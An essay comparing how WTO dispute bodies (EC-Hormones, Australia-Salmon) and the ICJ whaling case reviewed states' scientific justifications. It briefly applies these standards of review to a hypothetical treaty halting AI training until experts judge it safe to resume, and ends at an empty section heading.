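# How international tribunals review scientific justification: the WTO food-safety disputes, the ICJ whaling case, and decisions to resume AI training

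## The two treaties and the problem of judging science in court

Many treaties make a state's freedom to act depend on science. A government may ban a food, or let its ships kill otherwise protected whales, provided it has scientific grounds. When another government disputes those grounds, the case can go to an international tribunal, whose members are usually lawyers. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) first ruled on such a dispute in 1998, in *EC–Hormones*, which concerned a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, faced a similar task in 2014, when it ruled on Australia's challenge to Japanese research whaling in the Antarctic. No tribunal is known to have reviewed an expert finding that a halted programme of AI training may restart, but the tests from these cases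 bear on how a court could do so.

Judges in such cases cannot simply ask the scientists, because the scientists disagree, and legal training does not equip judges to decide which of them is right. In the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the two sides' experts disagreed over whether wax plugs from whales' ears give reliable ages and whether researchers still learn much from whales' stomachs.

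### How closely to look

The standard of review is how closely a tribunal examines a decision that someone else was entitled to make first. Under de novo review, the tribunal decides the question afresh. Under deference, it accepts the decision-maker's answer within limits, even if it might have answered differently. Most standards in practice fall between the two.

Suppose a school excuses a pupil from sport if a doctor certifies an injury, and the head teacher doubts a certificate. She could examine the injury herself, which would be de novo review. Or she could defer, and ask only whether a doctor saw the child and gave a reason that a competent doctor might give.

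A head teacher can take either method too far. If she examines knees herself, she will get some of them wrong and take over a judgement that the school rule left to doctors. If she accepts every certificate unread, the rule means nothing, since any family with an obliging doctor can get an exemption. The parties raised both objections in the whaling case. Australia argued that checking only for good faith, with a strong presumption in favour of the state that had issued the permits, would make the treaty's collective regime ineffective. Japan, replying to New Zealand, which had intervened, objected that the Court had no power to substitute its own assessment for that of the government granting a permit.

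Neither treaty contains a standard of review, so the tribunals had to find or build one.

### The SPS Agreement

The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, came into force with the WTO on 1 January 1995. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" to plant health. An SPS measure is, roughly, any rule a state uses to protect people, animals or plants on its territory from pests, from diseases that animals or plants carry, or from additives, contaminants and toxins in food. Quarantines, limits on pesticide residues and import bans can all qualify.

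Governments wanted the agreement because they distrusted each other's health rules. As tariffs fell, a state that wanted to protect its farmers could use a food-safety ban instead. The WTO Secretariat's 1998 introduction, reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), describes a restriction with no real health purpose as "a very effective protectionist device" that is hard to challenge because of its technical complexity. Prévost's *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement* likewise treats preventing protectionist misuse as the purpose of these rules. Requiring scientific evidence helps screen out such restrictions, because a government should struggle to produce evidence of a danger that does not exist. But an honest health rule can also rest on thin or disputed evidence, so the requirement may screen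 it out too.

Article 2.2 sets out the basic duties. A member may apply an SPS measure only to the extent necessary to protect life or health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". The verb "maintain" suggests a continuing duty, so a ban that had good support when a government adopted it could lose that support as research advances.

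Article 5.1 turns this into a procedure by requiring members to base their measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances", taking into account the assessment techniques that international organizations have developed. Article 5.2 lists what the assessment must consider. The list starts with available scientific evidence and also includes production processes, inspection and testing methods, the prevalence of particular pests or diseases, and ecological conditions. The assessment therefore covers conditions on farms and at borders as well as laboratory findings.

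Annex A defines risk assessment in two ways. For pests and diseases, the assessor must evaluate the "likelihood" that the organism will enter, establish itself or spread, given the measures the importing state might apply, as well as the biological and economic consequences. For additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food and animal feed, the assessor must evaluate the "potential for adverse effects" on health. Read literally, a state that keeps out foreign apples for fear of a plant disease must estimate how probable an outbreak is, while a state that bans a residue in beef must show something closer to a possibility of harm.

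These rules do not set how much risk a state must accept. Annex A defines the appropriate level of protection as the level the member itself considers appropriate, and notes that many members call it the "acceptable level of risk". Scientists estimate the risk, and the government decides whether to accept it. Other paragraphs of Article 5 limit how the government acts on that decision. It must avoid arbitrary distinctions between comparable situations if those distinctions lead to discrimination or disguised trade restrictions, and its measure may not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires.

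A measure that conforms to international standards is easier to defend because it is presumed lawful. For food safety, these standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies. Article 3.3 lets governments choose more protection than the standard gives "if there is a scientific justification", or as a consequence of the level of protection that they have chosen in accordance with Article 5. The second option leaves little room, if any, to avoid science, because a state that uses it must still comply with the relevant parts of Article 5, which begins with the risk assessment.

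Article 5.7 allows a member to adopt an SPS measure provisionally when the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient. The member must base the measure on the available pertinent information, including information from international organizations and from other members' measures. It must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time, which the treaty does not define in months or years.

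These articles don't specify how much evidence is "sufficient", or whether a measure is still "based on" an assessment when the assessors were divided or the government went further than they advised. The Appellate Body first tried to answer these questions in *EC–Hormones*.

### Panels and the Appellate Body

A government that believes another member has broken these rules can bring a case without that member's consent, because Article 11 of the SPS Agreement applies the WTO's general dispute procedure. A panel hears the case first, as Murrill explains in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. The WTO forms a new panel for each dispute. The panel establishes the facts, and if the case raises scientific or technical issues, it should seek advice from experts it chooses in consultation with the parties.

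Either side may then appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. The trading system that preceded the WTO had no appeal stage, and the University of Oslo's *List of definitions of key terms relevant for the WTO dispute resolution* counts the Appellate Body among the major innovations of the negotiations that created the WTO. According to the WTO's *Appellate Body*, it is a standing body of seven people, founded in 1995, which can uphold, modify or reverse a panel's legal findings. Three of the seven hear each case. They decide only issues of law and cannot send a case back to the panel for further work, according to *The Appellate Process* (2012).

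Both limits affect disputes about science. The Appellate Body does not rehear the scientific evidence, but whether a panel examined a government's science too closely or not closely enough is a question of law, so the Appellate Body had to decide how closely panels may look. If it finds that a panel asked the wrong question, it cannot send the case back to the panel, and the dispute may remain unresolved if the panel left too few facts on record. The Appellate Body lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Its earlier rulings remain the main source of law on how closely panels may review science.

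### The whaling convention

The other treaty, the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, is half a century older. Governments signed it in Washington on 2 December 1946, after whalers had spent decades exhausting one species and then moving to the next. Its preamble, in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), says the aim is the "proper conservation of whale stocks" to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Conservationists and whalers have each been able to quote the part that supports their position.

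Most of the convention's rules about catching whales are in an annex called the Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend. Each member government has one vote on the Commission. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but an amendment to the Schedule needs three-fourths. Article V also requires that amendments "shall be based on scientific findings". A government that objects within the set period, normally ninety days, is not bound by the amendment unless it withdraws its objection.

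The Commission relies on its Scientific Committee, created in 1950, for the findings. Member governments nominate most of the Committee's scientists. Since 1979 the Schedule has required governments to submit proposed research permits to the Committee for review before issuing them, but the Committee's comments are not binding. The International Court of Justice observed that when the Committee's members disagree, it generally refrains from formally adopting the majority view. Nick Gales, the chief scientist of the Australian Antarctic programme, complained in the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* that colleagues on the Committee often dismissed criticism as politically motivated or a matter of opinion, and that this made many scientists reluctant to take sides. This is one party's account, since Gales was an expert witness for Australia and the publisher is an Australian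 government body. But it fits the Court's description of a committee that rarely gives judges a settled answer.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Paragraph 10(e) of its *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) sets commercial catch limits at zero for all stocks, starting with the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 coastal season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected before the deadline. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan withdrew its own in stages that took effect in 1987 and 1988. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, so the zero limit still did not bind them as of the 2018 edition.

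The convention also contains an exception much older than this ban. Article VIII allows any member government, "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention", to grant its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government may set whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit", and killing whales in accordance with the article is exempt from the rest of the treaty, including the moratorium. The government must report each permit to the Commission at once and pass on scientific results at least yearly, as far as practicable. Permit holders must also process the whales as far as practicable, which in practice has meant selling the meat.

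The drafters of 1946 took the permit clause from a 1937 whaling agreement, made when commercial whaling was legal and research permits mattered little. The moratorium made the clause valuable, and Japan started its first Antarctic research programme under Article VIII in the 1987–88 season, immediately after the moratorium became binding on it. The convention does not define "scientific research". The words "thinks fit" clearly cover the number of whales and the conditions of the permit, but the text does not settle whether the government also makes the final decision on what counts as research. In 2014 the ICJ addressed that question by applying a test of objective reasonableness.

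### How a case reaches the ICJ

The ICJ hears contentious cases only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. The whaling convention has no clause on disputes, so joining it does not give that consent. States can consent to a single case by special agreement or accept the Court's jurisdiction in another treaty. They can also make a declaration under Article 36, paragraph 2, of the Court's Statute, which accepts its jurisdiction in advance in cases with any other state that has made one. Australia made such a declaration in March 2002 and Japan in July 2007, and Australia filed its case against Japan on 31 May 2010.

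States often attach exceptions to these declarations, and an opposing state may rely on them too. Australia's declaration excluded disputes about maritime boundaries and about the exploitation of disputed waters near them. Japan argued that this exclusion covered whaling off the part of Antarctica that Australia claims. The Court rejected the argument because the two countries had no overlapping claims there. If Japan had made no declaration, or if the exclusion had been a little wider, the judges might never have reached the science. WTO members have no comparable way to avoid a panel.

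### A restriction defended with science, an activity defended as science

In the WTO cases, a state restricts something, usually an import, and defends the restriction with science. The complaining government wants the restriction lifted and disputes the evidence of danger. In the whaling case, a state carried on an otherwise banned activity and defended it as science, under an exception to the ban. The government that wanted the whaling stopped disputed the claim that the killing served research.

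Deference has opposite effects at the WTO and the ICJ. When a WTO panel defers to the state that adopted a health measure, the measure stays in place, and if the panel was too trusting, exporters bear a cost and consumers pay more. When the ICJ defers to a state that has issued whaling permits, the killing continues, and the harm from too much trust falls on whales. A lawyer who applies a formula from one line of cases to the other therefore has to ask what it was used to protect.

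A treaty that halted the training of advanced AI models until experts found it safe to resume would put a court in the same position. Some governments would call the finding sound, and others would call it premature. The judges could not redo the experts' technical work, but they also could not accept the finding just because experts had signed it. The finding would lift a restriction, as a whaling permit does, but the dispute would be about the size of a risk, as in the food-safety cases.

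## EC–Hormones: when a measure is based on a risk assessment

### The ban and the complaints

Some farmers give cattle hormones so that the animals gain weight faster on less feed. They give oestradiol, a female sex hormone, through an ear implant containing 8 to 24 milligrams, according to the International Programme on Chemical Safety, which evaluates chemicals for UN agencies. Residues can remain in the meat. The United States and Canada allowed the practice, but the European Communities (EC), the name the European Union then used in trade disputes, did not.

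The dispute covered six hormones. Three of them, oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone, occur naturally in cattle and people. The other three, trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA), are synthetic. As the Appellate Body recounts in the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the EC prohibited hormones in livestock farming in July 1981, but let its member states continue to allow all of these except MGA for growth promotion while it studied their effects. The EC ended this exception in 1985. Its Court of Justice annulled the new law on procedural grounds in February 1988, and the EC adopted a substantively identical one within two weeks. Vets could still use the natural hormones to treat animals. The import ban took full effect in 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2012). The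 prohibition bound European farmers as well as foreign ones, so it was not the clearest case of the disguised protectionism that the SPS Agreement was meant to stop.

The United States responded with trade sanctions, which it kept in place until July 1996. Under the trading rules before the WTO, either side could veto a panel. Each government vetoed the panel the other proposed, so nobody ruled on the ban (Christoforou, 2000, *Settlement of Science-Based Trade Disputes in the WTO*). Christoforou was a legal adviser at the European Commission and put the EC's questions to the scientists in the later case.

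After the WTO removed the veto, the United States opened its complaint in January 1996, according to the panel report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (WTO, 1997). Canada soon brought its own. The same three panelists heard both cases and ruled against the EC in August 1997. The EC appealed, and the Appellate Body issued its report on 16 January 1998. It rejected an argument that the duty to assess risks covered only measures adopted after the SPS Agreement took effect in 1995. The duty therefore applied to the EC's ban, which was older but still in force.

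Codex, the international food-standards commission, had by then adopted standards for the five hormones other than MGA that accepted their use for growth promotion under good veterinary practice. The case note *European Communities restrictions on imports of beef treated with hormones* (1998) reports that the recorded vote was unusually close, 33 to 29 with 7 abstentions. The EC's ban was stricter than those standards, so it had to be based on a risk assessment. The panel had required the EC to prove that it was, but the WTO Appellate Body held that the complainants first had to present enough evidence that it was not, and found that they had done so.

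The EC put forward a mix of scientific evidence. It included the 1982 Lamming Report, by the EC's own scientific committees, and two reports from 1988 and 1989 by JECFA, the UN's expert committee on food additives. It also included the proceedings of a 1983 symposium on growth-promoting drugs and of a scientific conference the EC held in 1995, the 1987 monographs of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), five journal pieces, and the opinions of seven scientists who attended the hearing as members of the EC's delegation.

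### The plea for deference

On appeal the EC argued, among other things, that the panel had examined its decision too closely. It asked for a "deferential reasonableness standard", under which a panel would accept a government's inference from the data if the inference was scientifically plausible. The panel would check that the government had followed the required procedure but would not redo the investigation. The EC wanted this standard applied to its scientific assessment of the hormones, its choice of stricter protection than Codex offered, and its refusal to accept any added risk of cancer.

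The EC argued that panels should review all highly complex facts, including the health risks of toxins and contaminants, under a rule from another WTO treaty, the Anti-Dumping Agreement. That agreement governs extra duties on goods that exporters sell abroad too cheaply. Under its Article 17.6(i), a panel asks whether the national authorities established the facts properly and evaluated them in an unbiased and objective way. If they did, the panel must let the evaluation stand even if it would have reached a different conclusion.

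The WTO Appellate Body refused to apply the standard of review in Article 17.6 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement. The SPS Agreement contains no such rule, and the Appellate Body saw no sign that its drafters had meant to borrow one. When governments concluded the WTO treaties, their ministers decided to consider after three years whether Article 17.6 was "capable of general application", which they would hardly have needed to do if they thought it already applied generally. The Appellate Body also reasoned that the SPS Agreement divides authority between the WTO and its members, and that a tribunal that invents a standard of review may shift that division without the power to do so.

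This left Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's general rules on disputes, which requires every panel to make "an objective assessment of the facts of the case". The Appellate Body read that phrase as ruling out de novo review "as such", and said panels had been wise to refuse such review because they were poorly suited to it. The phrase also rules out total deference, since a panel that accepts whatever the national authorities found has not assessed anything. The Appellate Body allowed no deference to governments on legal questions, such as what "based on" means. Panels must interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules of international law.

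The "objective assessment" standard rules out both de novo review and total deference, but gives panels little guidance on the options between them. One panel might ask whether a government's studies were correct, another whether a competent regulator could have relied on them, and both could call their work objective. Christoforou blames the negotiators, who had concentrated on the substantive duties and left the rules on evidence, experts and review rudimentary.

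In 1994, two years before it became the complainant, the United States expected panels to show restraint. The case note quotes the statement its government sent to Congress that year with the bill to implement the WTO treaties. According to the statement, the SPS Agreement would not let a panel "substitute its scientific judgment" for that of the government maintaining a health measure. The statement pointed out that the treaty requires "scientific principles" rather than the best science, and "sufficient" evidence rather than a weighing of all the evidence.

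In practice, the Appellate Body in *EC–Hormones* deferred to the panel even where the panel had misread its experts. A government whose officials had made similar mistakes would have had no comparable protection. When the EC complained that the panel had distorted the evidence, the Appellate Body held that it would intervene only for an "egregious error" that called the panel's good faith into question. It found that the panel had misquoted one of its experts, Dr Lucier, on the size of the cancer risk, and had inaccurately described its experts' views on the misuse of hormones, but that neither mistake was serious enough to meet that standard.

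### What "based on" requires

The EC did better on the meaning of Article 5.1. The Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's reading and gave governments some of the discretion it had just refused them in its ruling on the standard of review.

The panel first applied a procedural test, which required evidence that European officials had taken a risk assessment into account, either when they adopted the ban or later. It found no mention of any study in the preambles of the directives and held that the EC had failed the test. The WTO Appellate Body found no basis for this test in the treaty. Whether officials took a study into account depends on what was in their minds, and they may consider it and then reject it. The Appellate Body held that "based on" refers to "a certain objective relationship" between the measure and the assessment, one that lasts and that an outsider can observe. The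 government may use an assessment carried out by another state or an international organization.

Suppose a minister bans a food dye after a newspaper campaign, and nobody in the ministry consults any scientific research. Some years later, a foreign food agency publishes an assessment which finds that the dye damages kidneys. Under the panel's approach, the ban would still fail, at least until officials formally considered the assessment. Under the Appellate Body's approach, the assessment now supports the ban, which can stand. Suppose instead that a ministry commissions an assessment, discusses it at length, and then bans a dye which the assessment has cleared. The ministry would satisfy the panel's procedural test, but the ban would lack the objective relationship to the assessment that the Appellate Body requires.

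One objection is that this lets governments act first and look for reasons afterwards. The Appellate Body was more worried that a procedural test could strike down rules that good evidence supported. Most health rules in force in 1998 dated from before the SPS Agreement, when officials had no reason to record which studies they had read. The treaty is also aimed at unjustified restrictions, and a ban on a dangerous dye protects people whatever the minister's motive. Under the Appellate Body's test, however, a tribunal learns little about whether the decision was made honestly.

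In its second step, the panel identified the scientific conclusion implicit in the ban, roughly that hormone-treated meat is unsafe, and asked whether it conformed to the conclusions of the studies. The Appellate Body called this comparison useful but held that requiring conformity was too strict. It said the results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, meaning "reasonably support" it, and described the link between the two as a "rational relationship". A government can therefore go somewhat further than its scientists advised if their findings reasonably support the measure.

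The meaning of "reasonably" depends partly on what the government may count as science, and the Appellate Body was generous on this point. In paragraph 194 of its report, it said that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion and may set out both mainstream and dissenting opinions. Governments usually follow the mainstream, but an equally responsible government may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". Doing so does not by itself break the rational relationship, especially if the risk is life-threatening and the government perceives a clear and imminent threat to public health. Whether the relationship exists must be decided case by case. According to *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO* (2006), governments and scholars later disagreed about whether only the majority view counts and what conditions a minority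 view must meet. The Appellate Body's ruling had answered the first question but only partly answered the second.

The Appellate Body also refused to set a minimum size of risk. The panel had described a risk assessment as an evaluation of the "potential or probability" of harm. For food contaminants, the treaty uses only "potential". Relying on dictionary definitions, the Appellate Body held that "potential" means possibility, while "probability" implies a higher degree of likelihood. The panel had also dismissed an estimate of between zero and one case in a million as "not a scientifically identified risk". The Appellate Body held that the panel was wrong to the extent that it meant to require a certain magnitude. A government may act on a very small risk, and the assessment need not quantify it.

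The risk must still be ascertainable. Science can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone, and the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the uncertainty that always remains is not a risk a government can rely on under Article 5.1. An assessment that finds a risk of one death in ten million could therefore support a ban in principle, but not one that finds no risk and adds that nobody can be completely sure.

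A risk assessment can also consider risks outside the laboratory. The panel had treated anything involving social or economic behaviour as "risk management", which it considered political and separate from science. The SPS Agreement does not contain that term, and the Appellate Body declined to read it into the text. It said the risk to evaluate is the one that exists "in the real world where people live and work and die".

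### Why the EC still lost

By this point the EC had won most of the arguments about Article 5.1. It did not have to prove what evidence its officials had read, it could rely on a minority scientific opinion, and it could act on a very small risk. It still lost, because the scientific evidence it submitted did not adequately support its ban.

The studies that dealt directly with hormones as growth promoters weakened the EC's case the most. The Lamming Report and the JECFA reports appeared to be proper risk assessments, and the panel accepted them as such. But they concluded that using the five hormones for growth promotion was safe, in most cases on condition that farmers followed good practice. JECFA even called an acceptable daily intake for oestradiol "unnecessary". Under any reading of "reasonably support", these findings of safety could not support a ban.

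The EC therefore relied on the IARC monographs and the writings of individual scientists, which did treat these hormones as a cause of cancer. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that these sources were relevant and showed a general risk, but said they were not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand". The treaty defines the assessment as an evaluation of harm from contaminants or toxins "in food", and none of the sources evaluated the residues left in meat after farmers had used hormones to fatten cattle. The panel's experts had also said that JECFA took the IARC data into account, and that the two bodies' conclusions complemented each other.

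In the transcript in the WTO panel's report, Christoforou pressed Dr Ritter, one of the panel's experts, on IARC's classification of oestrogens in group 1, the class for established human carcinogens. Ritter replied that they were "confusing apples and oranges". He had no doubt that oestrogens can cause cancer in people, and that the oestrogen circulating in a woman's own body strongly affects her risk of breast cancer. But the experts had spent two days on a different question, whether the amounts left in meat by growth promotion add a meaningful risk, of around one in a million. In his opinion they added no significant risk.

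The requirement of specificity makes sense for a substance that people's bodies already produce, because its risk depends almost entirely on the dose. The requirement is harder on a government facing a new substance, for which there may only be general studies of its chemical family. MGA came close to that situation. The EC argued that MGA imitates progesterone, so IARC's work on progestins, the family to which progesterone belongs, was highly relevant. Dr Lucier had told the panel that MGA was about thirty times as potent as progesterone. But no study before the panel showed how closely MGA resembled other progestins, or how its residues in meat affected people who ate them. Codex also had no standard for MGA.

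The United States and Canada did have studies of MGA. They had approved it based on their own assessments, which they declined to hand over because the material was confidential and belonged to companies. The EC objected that its opponents were benefiting from their own refusal to disclose. The Appellate Body answered that Article 11 did not oblige a panel to collect the data, and it upheld the finding that there was no risk assessment for MGA. Article 5.1 requires the state that restricts trade to have an assessment, and the EC had excluded MGA since 1981 without one. Still, this is the least comfortable part of the ruling, because the EC lost for lack of evidence that its opponents could have supplied. Which side should lose when such evidence is missing is a question about the burden of proof.

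The EC's most promising argument was that the studies had found the hormones safe under good veterinary practice, which did not establish that they were safe when farmers overdosed animals or implanted them in the wrong place and inspectors failed to notice. The panel had refused to consider this because, it reasoned, cheating and weak enforcement could arise with any substance and belonged to risk management. The Appellate Body called that refusal a fundamental legal error. It pointed to the inspection, sampling and testing methods listed in Article 5.2. It also said the logical inference from the studies was that, without good practice, the hormones "may or may not be" safe. The United States and Canada agreed at the hearing.

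That left open whether misuse of the hormones posed a risk, and the EC had no assessment to answer the question. A European Parliament inquiry into meat quality had led to a report in 1989, but the EC did not give the panel any of the original studies behind it. At the EC's 1995 conference, one workshop dealt with detection and control, and only one paper there discussed misuse systematically. The paper set out a theoretical framework but did not investigate what was happening on farms in the United States and Canada or at European borders, and the Appellate Body thought that at best it "may represent the beginning" of an assessment. Records of violations, residue tests on imported meat and an estimate of the doses that careless implanting produces might have been enough, without any breakthrough in cancer research. It is hard to see why the EC, after a decade of enforcement, did not assemble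 this evidence.

The Appellate Body also rejected the EC's argument that the precautionary principle could replace the missing assessment, and it upheld the finding that the ban violated Article 5.1. WTO members adopted the ruling on 13 February 1998 (WTO, *Dispute Settlement Reports 1998*), but the EC did not lift the ban, and retaliation followed.

### One extra cancer in a million

One piece of evidence did address hormone residues in meat and find a risk. Dr Lucier, one of the five scientists whom the panel consulted, presented it at the meeting with the experts in February 1997. He said that of every million women then alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases, he said, were related to all the oestrogens that women take in from outside their bodies, including those in eggs, meat, plants and fungi. He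 estimated that one of the 110,000 cases would come from eating meat containing oestrogen as a growth promoter, even if farmers used it as prescribed.

The panel thought Lucier was attributing the risk to all the oestrogen in treated meat, most of which would be there without treatment. The WTO Appellate Body corrected this, noting that he meant only the small fraction that farmers add. The correction helps the EC because it ties the risk to the practice that the EC had banned.

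In a footnote, the Appellate Body applied the estimate of one case per million to the EU's 1995 population of 371 million and got up to 371 people with cancer. That figure is too high because Lucier was speaking only of women. If about half the population was female, the figure is nearer 185. He was also counting women who would develop the disease at some time in their lives, so these cases would be spread over decades, at a rate of a few a year. And one in a million was the upper end of the estimate, which the panel had recorded as a range starting at zero.

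None of this made the estimate legally worthless, because the treaty sets no minimum size of risk. Ritter's threshold of around one in a million for a meaningful risk might guide a toxicologist, but the Appellate Body's ruling gives it no legal force, and Lucier's figure would have met it anyway. The Appellate Body objected to the source of the figure. It noted in paragraph 198 that Lucier did not present his opinion as the result of studies carried out "by him or under his supervision" that focused on residues in meat from treated cattle. It therefore found his "single divergent opinion" "not reasonably sufficient to overturn" the contrary conclusions of the studies that had examined such residues.

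### Whether the two passages fit together

Paragraph 194 lets a government follow a respected minority. Four paragraphs later, a respected scientist in the minority was not enough.

A defender of the ruling can point out that paragraph 194 refers to divergent views from qualified scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand". Lucier was qualified, but he did not claim to have investigated hormone residues in beef. The Appellate Body held IARC, a far weightier source, to the same requirement, so it did not single out a lone dissenter. The passage also gives minority science the most room when a government perceives a clear and imminent danger, and one case per million women over a lifetime is hardly imminent. The defender can add that Lucier gave his figure at an oral hearing, without a paper that anyone could check. If that were enough, a government could defend almost any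 ban by finding one credentialed person willing to name a number, and Article 5.1 would exclude very little.

Critics of paragraph 198 can also point out that the words about investigating the particular issue come from a sentence on when disagreement shows that the science is uncertain. The sentence that allows governments to act on a divergent opinion requires only "qualified and respected sources", and the panel itself had chosen Lucier. The word "overturn" is a bigger problem, because a minority opinion that had to overturn the majority's conclusions would have to be the stronger of the two, and would then hardly need special permission. The test in paragraph 193 was whether the science reasonably supports the measure, and a minority view can provide that support even if most scientists disagree with it. Asking whether Lucier outweighed JECFA looks like the weighing of evidence that the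 United States had told Congress the treaty did not require.

The demand for Lucier's own studies is also odd. Expert committees such as JECFA mostly evaluate data that other people have produced. Nobody could confirm a risk of this size by counting patients. Among a million women of whom about 110,000 will develop breast cancer, chance typically moves the total by around 300 in either direction, so one extra case would be undetectable. Any figure like Lucier's has to be calculated. But some calculations are better founded than others. Lucier could have combined measurements of the oestrogen in treated meat, his own or someone else's, with published data on how cancer risk rises with dose. The hearing record contains his result but not that working.

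The outcome in paragraph 198 can be reconciled with paragraph 194, but the word "overturn" in paragraph 198 is harder to reconcile. The two passages are consistent if Lucier's opinion failed because it lacked a specific, checkable basis. On that reading, a written assessment by Lucier alone that reached the same one-in-a-million estimate from residue data could have supported the ban, despite the opposition of every committee the EC had cited. If "overturn" has its usual meaning, the same assessment would have failed unless it was more convincing than the committees' conclusions. The first reading is better because the second leaves paragraph 194 with almost no effect. The Appellate Body did not have to choose between them because the EC produced no such assessment.

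## How closely a panel may examine a state's risk assessment

In *EC–Hormones* the EC lost because it had no assessment that supported its ban. Even if a government has one, a complainant can argue that the government's scientists did poor work. In three later cases, about salmon, the same hormones, and apples, the Appellate Body worked out how far a panel may test the assessment.

### Likelihood and possibility

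Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon to keep out fish diseases, and Canada challenged the ban. Australia relied on a 1996 report that covered 24 diseases. In a 1995 draft, Australian officials had recommended admitting salmon without heads, gills or guts, under certain conditions. Dr Rodgers, one of the panel's experts, thought the draft more useful because its writers had evaluated the data and concluded that the risk was negligible. In the final version they seemed to give more weight to the unknowns, and came closer to calling the risk unacceptable.

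The panel doubted that the 1996 report was a risk assessment, but assumed that it was and continued its analysis. The WTO Appellate Body, which heard the case later in 1998, refused to rely on that assumption. It held that under the treaty's definition for pests and diseases, assessors must do three things. They must identify the diseases and the damage these could cause. They must evaluate the likelihood that the diseases will enter, establish themselves or spread, along with the consequences. They must also evaluate that likelihood under the measures the government might apply.

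Australia's officials had done only the first of these. The Appellate Body read "likelihood" as probability, so concluding that a disease might arrive was not enough. It rejected the panel's suggestion that "some" evaluation of likelihood would do. Assessors may express likelihood in words rather than numbers, for instance by calling a risk low, but they must do more than state that the risk exists. The panel had found that parts of the report contained only "general and vague statements of mere possibility".

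The report also listed five policies, from requiring heat treatment to requiring only that the fish be gutted, but it did not substantially evaluate how well each would reduce the overall risk. A government considering a total ban needs to know how much of the risk would remain if the salmon arrived as fillets.

This sounds stricter than *EC–Hormones*, in which the Appellate Body had accepted a mere possibility of harm. The difference comes from the treaty's two definitions of risk assessment, which refer to the "potential" for harm from contaminants in food but the "likelihood" of pests and diseases. The EC argued in the salmon case that the drafters could not have intended to require a higher probability for one type of risk than for the other, but the Appellate Body replied that the wording was too different to support that reading. Even so, Australia could have banned salmon over a very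 unlikely disease if its officials had evaluated how unlikely it was.

The Appellate Body added that unknown and uncertain elements do not excuse a government from this duty. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues that the likelihood requirement sometimes violates a state's right to choose its own level of protection. For example, a state may choose to accept no risk at all, as the Appellate Body recognised. If its scientists can establish only that a disease might arrive, that level of protection calls for a ban, but Article 5.1 does not allow one. Australia, however, was able to meet the requirement. According to Taylor, it lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import rules, and a later panel found that all but one of them rested on appropriate risk analyses.

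In the salmon case, the Appellate Body checked whether the assessors had answered the questions in the treaty. It did not have to decide what a panel should do when assessors have answered those questions but other scientists think the answers are wrong.

### The EC's second attempt

That problem arose when the EC tried again to justify its hormone ban. After the 1998 ruling, the European Commission paid for 17 studies of hormone residues in beef, as the Appellate Body recounts in the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC–Hormones Dispute* (2008). An EC scientific committee on veterinary measures and public health reviewed the evidence and concluded in April 1999 that all six hormones posed a risk to consumers, although the evidence was stronger for some than for others.

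The committee's main concern was oestradiol-17β, which it called a "complete carcinogen", meaning that it both starts tumours and helps them grow. The committee could not quantify the risk from the data or identify a safe dose for any of the six hormones. It was most worried about children who had not reached puberty. It reviewed its opinion in 2000 and again in 2002, when it had the results of all 17 studies, and kept its conclusions both times. In 2002 it also reported that misplaced and repeated implants seemed to be frequent and could put highly contaminated meat into the food supply. The EC had lacked such evidence in 1998.

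In September 2003 the EC made permanent its ban on meat from cattle treated with oestradiol. It made the ban for the other five hormones provisional, relying on Article 5.7. It then told the WTO that it had complied with the 1998 ruling. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their trade sanctions in place, so the EC brought a case against them. The panel decided that it could not rule on the sanctions without examining the new ban.

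The main scientific dispute was whether oestradiol is genotoxic, meaning that it damages DNA. The EC's committee thought some substances that the body makes from oestradiol damage DNA, and inferred that any extra exposure from meat was a potential risk. If oestradiol does not damage DNA in living animals, there may be a safe dose, and the residues in beef may be below it.

The panel consulted six experts individually, and they disagreed. Dr Boobis said there was no good evidence that oestradiol damages DNA in living animals, and that the evidence was against it. Dr Guttenplan pointed to a study that found such damage in the skin of mice, and considered the evidence much stronger than before. Dr Cogliano thought neither side had demonstrated its position on a safe dose. In his view, the EC was interpreting the available evidence under a different assumption from the United States and Canada.

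The panel summarized these answers at length. It said it had sometimes followed the majority and sometimes accepted the opinion that seemed most specific and best supported. It then ruled against the EC on two grounds. The committee had evaluated the dangers of oestrogens in general, but not whether those dangers arise from eating meat from treated cattle, and the evidence it cited did not support its conclusions about DNA damage and cancer.

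### The Appellate Body's four steps

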